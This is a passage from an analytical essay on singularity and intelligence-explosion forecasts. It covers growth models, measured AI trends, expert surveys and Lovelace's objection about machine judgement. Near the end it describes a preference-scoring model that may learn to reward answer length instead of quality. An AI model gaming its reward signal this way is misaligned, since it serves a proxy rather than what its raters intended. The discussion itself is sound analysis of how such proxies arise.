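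Kurzweil fits the law poorly. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, the year he gives for the singularity. That is 27 years past Maes's cutoff of seventy. A defender of the law could point out that Kurzweil expects medicine to keep him alive until then, but adjusting each forecaster's life expectancy to suit the forecast would make the law impossible to disprove.

### Who benefits from the belief

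Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of movements that they think motivate the pursuit of AGI. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope humans will expand beyond their present biological and earthly limits, effective altruists try to do the most good with their resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. As Fisher and Severini summarise the argument, these movements' optimism about technology comes less from science than from a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and to a new eugenics.

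Gebru and Torres use a genealogical method, tracing ideas back through the people and texts that passed them on. This can expose aims that people who now hold a belief take for granted, such as an assumption about which kinds of people the future should contain, but it can't establish whether the belief is true. For example, AI Impacts tested the Maes–Garreau law with the correlation coefficient, which came from Francis Galton and Karl Pearson. Both were eugenicists, but that doesn't make the result of −0.017 any less reliable.

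People in the bundle also disagree about whether to slow AI research or speed it up. Some effective altruists spend their money on preventing an AI catastrophe, while others with a transhumanist outlook want AI to arrive as soon as possible. They may share an ideology, but it can't by itself explain this disagreement.

Researchers' response to funding cuts in the 1970s suggests that money affects how people talk about AI. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, describe how the pioneers of AI quickly won generous American funding, how promising early results led to optimistic predictions, and how major funders cut back from 1974 when few practical uses had followed. For about a decade afterwards, many researchers avoided the term "AI" and said they worked on machine learning or pattern recognition, evidently with funders in mind. The interest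 in funding therefore doesn't always favour grand claims, since in this case it led researchers to describe their work more modestly.

If interests shape belief, people with more at stake should expect AI sooner. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who make public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, and that AGI researchers appear more optimistic than AI researchers in general.

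Both findings fit the interest explanation, but selection would produce them too. Someone who already thinks AGI is near has more reason to work on it and to talk about it in public than someone who thinks it is a century away. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people over time to see whether their forecasts shorten after they acquire a stake.

Believers may also gain influence. In May 2023, many prominent researchers signed a statement that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited developers' alarm when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a divided field as united. Ganascia makes a similar complaint about Altman's warnings.

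Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who signed, had left Google that same month over his fears about AI. Critics who think people spread alarm for money will have trouble explaining his departure. Everyone who speaks in public gains some attention, including people who call the singularity a myth, so critics who say Hinton gained attention could say the same of them.

Altman shows the same difficulty from the other side. In 2021 he wrote of an "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable" future. He has also warned of the dangers of AI, and by July 2026 he was saying that the singularity had begun. All of these statements could have a commercial motive, since great promises attract investors and warnings make the product sound powerful. The investor Marc Andreessen adds another motive for warnings, that regulation might protect established companies from new competitors and open-source software.

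When the head of a laboratory announces the singularity, a critic can say that he wants investment, and when a laboratory calls for AI development to slow down, the same critic can say that it wants to protect its lead. If the critic would explain opposite statements by self-interest just as readily, neither statement tests that explanation. We can test it by looking at whether companies act in ways that lose them money. A company that cares only about profit should favour rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, and it should not hold back a profitable product for long while its rivals go on selling theirs. Holding back such a product would count against the commercial explanation, unless the company had another reason to wait, such as fear of being sued.

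Scepticism can be profitable too. Andreessen, who dismisses pessimists as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", invests in AI and would presumably prefer less regulation of it. Eden reports that an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for voicing concern. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2018 that companies could use scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as tobacco companies used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. He was warning of a possibility, and thought most of the scepticism up to then was honest.

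Both sides have interests at stake, so we can't settle the matter by asking who profits. Eden objects that critics treat concern about AI as illegitimate instead of answering it. He adds that they often attack film plots about malevolent robots, while serious authors worry about machines that are indifferent to us.

### Shielding the belief from refutation

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made testability the mark of science, used "historicism" for the view that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has accused Kurzweil of "unscientific historicism". But Snooks wants to replace Kurzweil's model with a more dynamic model of the same cosmic history, which would probably not have satisfied Popper.

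Popper objected that historicists mistake trends for laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and someone who hasn't identified those conditions can't say when it will end. Children grow taller every year, for example, but stop when they reach adulthood. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, but this reply also protects his law from refutation. If chips stop improving, he can say that their successor hasn't arrived yet. He could make the law testable by setting a limit, for example by agreeing that it has failed if computing speed per dollar doesn't double within the next ten years.

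Armstrong and Sotala propose judging how far to trust a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law did well on this test because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the timing of past economic revolutions to predict that another is due, did worse because it conflicts with many plausible ideas about history. For instance, anyone who thinks the Industrial Revolution depended on a lucky accident can't also treat its date as part of a regular pattern.

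Popper also argued that the course of history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can predict a discovery in full without already having made it. If human-level AI requires ideas that nobody has had, nobody can work out when it will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala make a similar distinction between "grind", which is a large amount of ordinary work, and "insight". People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, and even the predicted release dates of video games are seldom far off. But mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because the proof needs an insight. Forecasters who infer the date of AI from the speed of processors treat its development as grind, often without giving a reason.

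This makes such forecasts unreliable, but they can still be refuted. A detective can reasonably expect to solve one of fifty open cases this month without knowing which, and at the end of the month we can see whether she was right. Fifteen of the 95 dated predictions in the database had failed by 2012.

The shielding may happen in the group as a whole. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years. The failed predictions had used similar timeframes, and AI Impacts found much the same pattern before and after 2000. The expected date moved later as time passed. Ganascia's complaint about moving dates failed because he had combined two people's forecasts, but it has better support here, since the group's expected date can keep moving even if no individual changes their forecast.

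Journalists and other non-experts predicted a date about twenty years away slightly more often than experts did, in 13 cases out of 33. Researchers could benefit from such a forecast because it makes their work seem important and can't be checked until they have retired, but the non-experts had no career in AI research to protect. They may have copied the experts, or perhaps people with little to go on tend to say twenty years when they mean "not soon, but I hope to see it". Under either explanation, the repeated postponement of the date is a reason to distrust the forecasters.

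Ballatore and Natale think that failure helps keep alive the belief they call the myth of the thinking machine. They identify five ideas in it: thought is calculation with symbols, the brain is equivalent to a computer, a thinking machine is feasible in the near future, computer scientists are heroes about to build one, and computers will surpass people in every field. In an earlier study of popular science magazines, they found both enthusiastic and critical articles as far back as the 1960s. The argument never stopped, and it kept the question in the public eye. They compare this with parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, where controversy has also sustained the field and both camps claim to be the sceptics.

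Ballatore and Natale use "myth" to mean a belief with a strong hold on the public imagination, whether or not it is true, and they take no position on whether a thinking machine is possible. They argue that success, like failure, sustains the myth, because each program that does one narrow task well revives the hope of a machine that can do everything. A belief that both success and failure strengthen looks shielded from evidence, but it may still be true. People were right to keep believing in powered flight through many failed attempts, although a flying machine was easier to recognise than a thinking machine would be.

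Vague terms protect a prediction from refutation better than a distant date does. Adams's deadline of 2025 has passed, and a strict reader will say that he was wrong, since progress has not become a vertical line. A generous reader could point to Altman's announcement of July 2026 and say that Adams missed by about a year. They can't settle the matter until they agree on what to measure. Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which can be proved wrong once people agree on the rules of the test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. But Kurzweil has also called the singularity our destiny, so we have to judge one claim at a time whether it is shielded from refutation.

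Fisher and Severini suspect that weak believers rely on the strong ones without noticing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and turned to surveys of experts. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and only 31% of those invited to take the more recent survey replied. People who think AGI is a serious subject are more likely to attend such conferences and to answer such surveys. If the respondents got their opinions from Vinge and Kurzweil, Bostrom was still relying on the arguments he had rejected, now presented as expert opinion. Fisher and Severini don't show that this happened, and Bostrom and his co-author themselves pointed out that the sample might be biased.

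A prediction can also change the event it predicts, which Popper called the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to prevent it. Fisher and Severini think this could happen with AGI, because governments and companies that believe it is inevitable will race to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, if its customers all withdraw their money. But belief can only bring about things that are possible, and no one has built a working perpetual motion machine despite centuries of belief in them.

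## Growth models, measured trends and expert forecasts

Good's intelligence explosion can happen only if each improvement in AI does enough to speed up research on the next. Economists and computer scientists have written this condition as an equation, which makes the claim testable in principle.

### A simple model

Let I stand for the intelligence of the best AI systems. The simplest model is

dI/dt = kI^p

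The left-hand side is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly the current level of intelligence affects that speed. If p is 0, the level has no effect. Doubling the intelligence doubles the speed if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

Suppose that I is 1 at the start and k is 0.5 a year. Intelligence then grows as follows:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
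|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no limit |

For p = 1.5 the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/4)², which grows without limit as year four approaches. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before; when p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time; and when p is above 1, each doubling takes less time. So people who disagree about the intelligence explosion mostly disagree about p. This is hard to settle early because, as the table shows, the three cases differ by about a tenth after one year, and nobody can measure intelligence that precisely.

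Energy and chips are limited, so growth cannot reach a literal infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes in one. He thinks a model that predicts one can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of the growth before it fails, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

A famous precedent for taking the infinity literally dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type, with p = 2, to two thousand years of world population. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026), but that date has passed and the population is still finite.

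Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI developers improve their systems in rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets this condition, because its rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on. But if designing and making a chip never takes less than six months, speed doubles every six months after the third year. It rises about 65,000-fold in ten years, but this is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity in a finite time.

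Ord expects something similar for AI research. Progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time could not get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speedup in research that left the shape of the curve unchanged would force society to cope with a decade of progress every year.

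### Chalmers and diminishing returns

In 2010, Chalmers argued that we should expect AI more intelligent than people to lead to superintelligence. He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, intelligence would have increased more than tenfold.

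If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they never total more than about 21%. Chalmers considers this possibility but thinks the gains are more likely to increase. He points out that fairly small differences in ability between people, such as between Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they can design.

The example shows that a little more ability can matter a lot when important discoveries remain to be made. Turing worked on computers when almost nobody had thought about them. The same advantage might matter less after a thousand machines of his ability had already studied the subject.

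Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, gave diminishing returns as one of six objections to the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He observed that most AI systems improve quickly at first and then become much harder to improve. Even a machine that improved itself for ever might not get far. If each gain is half the size of the previous one, its intelligence rises from 1 to 1½, then to 1¾, and never reaches 2.

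Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered Walsh's objections one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He came to a similar conclusion but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. He argues, among other things, that a limit on intelligence may lie so far above us that it makes no practical difference. This is a good reply to the argument that machines will stay near our level because a limit exists, but it doesn't answer Walsh's example, in which the machine stops at twice its original intelligence. Neither has a measurement to show whether the limit is low, as Walsh's argument requires, or high, as Yampolskiy's does.

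In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence will then grow very fast for a long time. He argues that discoveries get harder to make, just as fish get harder to catch in a pond when none are put back, because those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and capital as the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold.

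Growth this fast and this sustained is rare, so Thorstad also argues that its defenders need strong evidence, and that we should consider such growth unlikely until they provide it. Bostrom had offered some evidence by assuming that the intelligence of AI systems doubles every 18 months. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's paper, he replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence.

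Thorstad's examples show that ideas get harder to find, but an intelligence explosion might happen anyway. Moore's law survived an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity because research effort grew to match. The chip industry had to train and hire people to do this, which is slow and expensive. If AI systems do the research, each improvement can also enlarge the research workforce, because halving the computing power a program needs allows twice as many copies to run on the same hardware. An explosion would then depend on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's figures come from industries where people did the research, so they are evidence of how quickly the problems get harder, but not of how quickly a workforce of AI systems could grow.

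A thousand copies of one program may not be worth a thousand researchers. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper that defends the singularity hypothesis against critics such as Thorstad, uses the example of duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. It argues that the copies would start with the same knowledge but could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that hired more people would have to settle for weaker candidates. A commenter replied that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. Both are probably right, because ten Avas would be very useful but the ten-thousandth may well add little.

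### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that the singularity's defenders mistake the beginning of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. An S-curve rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Sunflowers and the sales of many new products grow this way, and world population appears to as well. Thorstad notes that the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that the United Nations expects it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

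If we add a ceiling of 100 to the simple model with p = 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI(1 − I/100). After four years I is 6.9, compared with 7.4 without the ceiling. After ten years it is 60 instead of 148, and after twenty years it is just under 100 instead of about 22,000. Someone with only the first four years of data could hardly tell which curve the growth was following.

Modis is right that we can't tell from a rising curve where it will stop, and Ganascia makes the same objection to extending Moore's law. But early growth can't show that AI will level off soon either, because the first four years would look almost the same with a ceiling of 10,000. If the ceiling is far above human ability, AI can follow an S-curve and still become superintelligent before it levels off.

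### Estimates for AI research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to estimate whether a workforce of AI researchers would make progress fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. The paper has 22 signatories, including Bengio, Hinton and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition doesn't require anything to become infinite, so an observer could check whether an explosion had happened, although they admit that it is tricky to say exactly when one has begun.

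They take an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, then E is proportional to A and the equation reduces to the simple model with p = 1 + λ − β.

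Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is about 1.39. The signatories assume that software quality now doubles every four and a half months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and within a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today. Under the same equation, progress would become infinitely fast after about 19 months, only two months after reaching ten times today's speed. The equation must fail before then, and it may fail well before progress is ten times as fast.

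The value of λ is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord explains that the theory normally assumes the rate would less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, so smaller values of both could still give an explosion, but a slower one.

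The estimates are also very uncertain. Chan and colleagues report them as the ratio of λ to β, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the range of plausible values extends below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on having more chips. The underlying study also counted researchers by the names on published papers, which is a rough guide to how much work people did.

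Computing power might also hold the research back directly, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues consider anything from 2 million to 200 million reasonable, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. But adding researchers without adding chips for their experiments won't increase research output in proportion.

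Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments how a large model will behave, but some techniques work well only at a large scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose that a company test this by giving some teams more computing power and others more researchers, and comparing the results. They concede that the experiment would be expensive.

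Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, which sets the kind of minimum generation time that Ord has in mind. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far this can go.

### What the trends measure

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. The simple growth model predicts shortening doubling times if p is above 1. But spending on chips and staff also grew quickly in those years, so the trend doesn't show that AI was speeding up its own development.

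A small change in the doubling time has a large effect on forecasts. A system that can do 16-hour tasks would manage about a month's work after two years if its horizon doubled every seven months, but about two years' work if it doubled every three months. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend and tentatively suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

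METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and METR warns against trusting estimates beyond that. The best model had reached this limit by May 2026, so new tests will be needed to tell whether the doubling time is still falling.

Ord's more basic objection is that a time horizon, like the average time a machine runs before it breaks down, can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake. If that chance is 99%, the system has an even chance of finishing a 69-hour task. At 99.9%, the task length rises to 693 hours, and at 100% it is infinite. The system has only gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable at one kind of work, and it might still be unable to learn a new kind.

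The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score. According to Epoch, the best score has risen faster since the spring of 2024 than it did before, at a fairly steady rate of about 14 points a year. Whether this growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale used for capability. Cunningham and colleagues take capability to be the exponential of the score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7, and a steady rise in the score means exponential growth in capability. On their scale, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is almost nine million times as capable.

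They choose this scale for mathematical convenience, and their conclusions don't depend on it. But the choice illustrates a problem with any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. Thorstad doubts a claim that the intelligence of AI systems has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. In 2016, Eden still listed as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

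Good's argument depends on AI getting better at making AI, though, and we can examine that more directly, without a general measure of intelligence.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September 2026 it published an index of its own research. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Independent evaluators should check these figures, because Anthropic's own models made the ratings and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress, which is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company.

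These findings are compatible, because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster, a week's work still takes 55% of a week, and output rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, output would only double. The 80% figure measures a share of the code, not how long the rest of the work takes.

Estimates of AI's overall effect on productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2025 study which found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers thought AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, but the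 estimates have clearly risen.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1. The second is how much AI's capability rises as algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5. The third, how much research effort rises with each extra point on Epoch's index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

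Nobody has measured that number. For a rough estimate, they accept the fourfold gain and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger.

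This is the most direct test of Good's mechanism so far, and AI doesn't pass it, but the result depends on the inputs. The paper assumes that the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, but also lists a more recent estimate of a tenfold rise. With the tenfold figure and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster too, since OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months, and that would raise the threshold again. The data are still too poor to show whether AI is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies would need to publish to settle the question, including how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

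Even then, the answer would apply only to the period measured. Cunningham and colleagues warn of growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own training that are easy to check and then stalls on the others. Suppose a training run has two stages of 50 days each. If AI cuts one stage to a single day, the run is almost twice as fast, but further work on that stage can save only one more day. Ord argues more generally that an explosion depends on how the growth equation behaves at levels of ability nobody has yet reached, so current measurements can be evidence for or against an explosion but can't settle whether one will happen.

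The bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a more confident forecast, an update published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to its title, it "looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all". The date is close enough that critics can check the forecast fairly soon.

### What experts expect

Surveys of experts have mostly covered human-level AI. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About a fifth of those invited replied, 352 in all. Thorstad reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. In the survey that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*, the date for the 50% chance was similar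 (2050), but the date for the 90% chance was much earlier (2070).

The answers depended on the wording. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and they gave dates many decades later than those given for every task. But a job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The researchers can't have had a settled view about when human-level AI would arrive if the dates differed so much between two descriptions of the same event.

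In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events of all kinds. It set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming such agreement is reached by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

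The experts' date is the same as in Bostrom's survey more than a decade earlier. This might mean that experts have been consistent, or that they now demand more of AGI. Based on recent test results, the Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Surveys like these show what experts believe and are good evidence that they disagree. They don't show whether there will be an intelligence explosion, because human-level AI might arrive in 2050 and then improve slowly. A METR study from August 2025 addressed that question more directly. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, by 2029, effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

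If this happens, it won't prove either group wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. We would need many such forecasts to tell which group forecasts better. A superforecaster's record is also of limited use for an unprecedented event, because it comes from forecasting elections, wars and prices, where there are plenty of past cases to learn from.

### Bengio's two statements

Bengio's blog post *Superintelligence* answered a newspaper article from January 2022 and criticised predictions that AI would overtake the human brain by 2029 or be a billion times smarter by mid-century. The article also repeated Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in this century. Bengio wrote that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can stall for decades, as physics has in trying to unify the forces of nature, or leap ahead after a breakthrough. He advised that the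 more precise such a forecast is, the less people should trust it.

In September 2026 he signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, which says that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. This need not contradict his blog post, in which he was confident that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves. He doubted only that anyone could say when, and that the machines would be wildly more intelligent, since some problems become exponentially harder as they grow and nobody knows the limits of intelligence.

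The paper argues that an explosion is possible but doesn't give a date for superintelligence. It describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and names measurements that would help show how likely an explosion is. He could therefore have endorsed most of it without changing his mind.

He seems to have changed his mind about the pace of research. "Within a few years" is the kind of forecast he had said nobody could justify. He had reason to reconsider, because in early 2022 there were no time horizons and no figures for how much of a company's research AI did. But his old objection still has some force, because the forecast for mid-2028 extends a trend, and we can't tell from a trend that researchers are about to get stuck.

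Bengio's position on what governments should do hardly changed. The paper says that they should prepare before anyone knows whether an explosion is coming, because there may be no time afterwards. In the earlier blog post, he wrote that it was best to start regulating AI right away because nobody knew how fast it would advance.

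## Is machine judgement bounded by rules that people taught?

AI can take over AI research only if it can tell which ideas are worth trying. According to an old objection, a machine can make such choices only by standards that people gave it. If that is right, faster machines would speed up research but people would still direct it, and Good's chain of self-improving machines would depend on human judgement at every step.

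### Lovelace's note and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last of the long notes she added, she denied that the engine could produce anything original: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, but she also warned against underrating it once the first excitement had passed.

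Under Lovelace's remark, people must know which operations to order, but they don't need to know the answer. She gave the example of the moon's motion, where astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients and agreed exactly on only 101. The engine could remove their errors of calculation, so even a machine that originates nothing can correct mistakes made by the people who give it orders.

Turing (1950) agreed that the machines Lovelace knew of gave her no reason to think a machine could learn, but he argued that this didn't mean none could. With enough storage and speed, he wrote, the Analytical Engine itself could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns. He answered the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking whether any person can be certain that his own original work was not simply "the growth of the seed planted in him by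 teaching".

Ganascia relies on Turing's remark that machines can surprise us, but a machine can surprise us without exercising judgement. Turing's reply about learning is more useful here. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. This sounds contradictory, because the machine's rules should already describe how it will react to anything, including its education. Turing answered that learning changes only the more modest rules, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Presumably he meant that the framers set out how to make laws but did not write later ones, such as today's tax code. Similarly, someone who writes a learning program decides how it changes, and may be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

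Turing thought a machine might produce some of its own rules of judgement by induction, which means generalising from cases. These rules guide the choice of the next step in an argument. Logic permits many steps at any point, and a brilliant reasoner differs from a poor one in choosing well among them. A teacher might supply other rules, such as dropping a method once another has proved quicker.

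### The argument in premises

The modern form of Lovelace's objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People supply the rules, examples or goals that a machine works from.
2. The machine only applies what people have supplied.
3. Therefore, it cannot judge by a standard of its own.

The first premise is true of every AI system so far, if only because people built them all. The second is less secure because "applies" can be meant strictly or loosely. A customs clerk who looks up the duty on a crate of oranges applies a rule in the strict sense. An apprentice who has watched someone grade a hundred crates and then grades one herself applies what she has seen only in a much looser sense, because she had to work out what the grader was looking for. The premise gives the conclusion less support as the meaning of "applies" gets looser.

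The answer also depends on what makes a standard one's own. If it must be free of other people's influence, people may not have such standards either. If the system only has to work out the standard without being given it, we have to look at how particular systems learn.

### What people fix in four designs

Expert systems, which raised great hopes in the early 1980s, come closest to Lovelace's description. Ganascia explains in The UNESCO Courier that these systems used specialists' knowledge to reproduce the specialists' thought processes. A medical system might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck should be tested for meningitis. People wrote the rules and so set the standard for a good diagnosis. The system only worked out what those rules implied for a particular patient. Its conclusion might surprise the specialists if it followed from three hundred rules together,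 but anyone who disputed it could trace it back to rules that a person wrote.

A system that learns from labelled examples receives answers without the rules behind them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 pairs of AI research ideas, each labelled with the idea that had performed better in published tests. They also gave it a program that looked up earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, its accuracy at picking the better idea rose from 52% before training to 77% after.

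In this design, people fixed the question, the examples and the labels, and the system found what tends to distinguish the better idea. Like Turing's ignorant teacher, Wen and colleagues did not know what that was. They had to run further tests to check that the system wasn't simply favouring newer ideas, longer descriptions or famous laboratories, and they found only a slight bias towards length.

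A program trained on labels from doctors' opinions about moles will tend to reproduce those opinions, including mistakes that the doctors share, but one trained on laboratory results for the same moles can do better than the doctors. Wen and colleagues took their labels from experimental results, so people's opinions did not determine the correct answers, although people did choose the question.

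No experiment could settle much of what chatbots are asked, such as which of two letters of condolence is better. Developers can ask people instead, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a method for doing so. People say which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that model. People supply a sample of preferences, and the system finds a standard that extends to answers nobody has rated, as well as ways of meeting it.

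That standard may differ from the one people intended. Suppose raters usually preferred the longer of two answers because it was more thorough. The scoring model might then learn to reward length itself, which most raters would reject. The standard would be the machine's own in the limited sense that no rater meant to teach it, but it would not be good judgement.

Self-play uses no human examples or opinions. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. People fixed the rules of the game, the signal for a win, the design of the neural network, and the procedures for searching ahead and for learning. They gave it no human games, and it began with random moves. It learned the rest, including how to estimate which side would probably win from a given position. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100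 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

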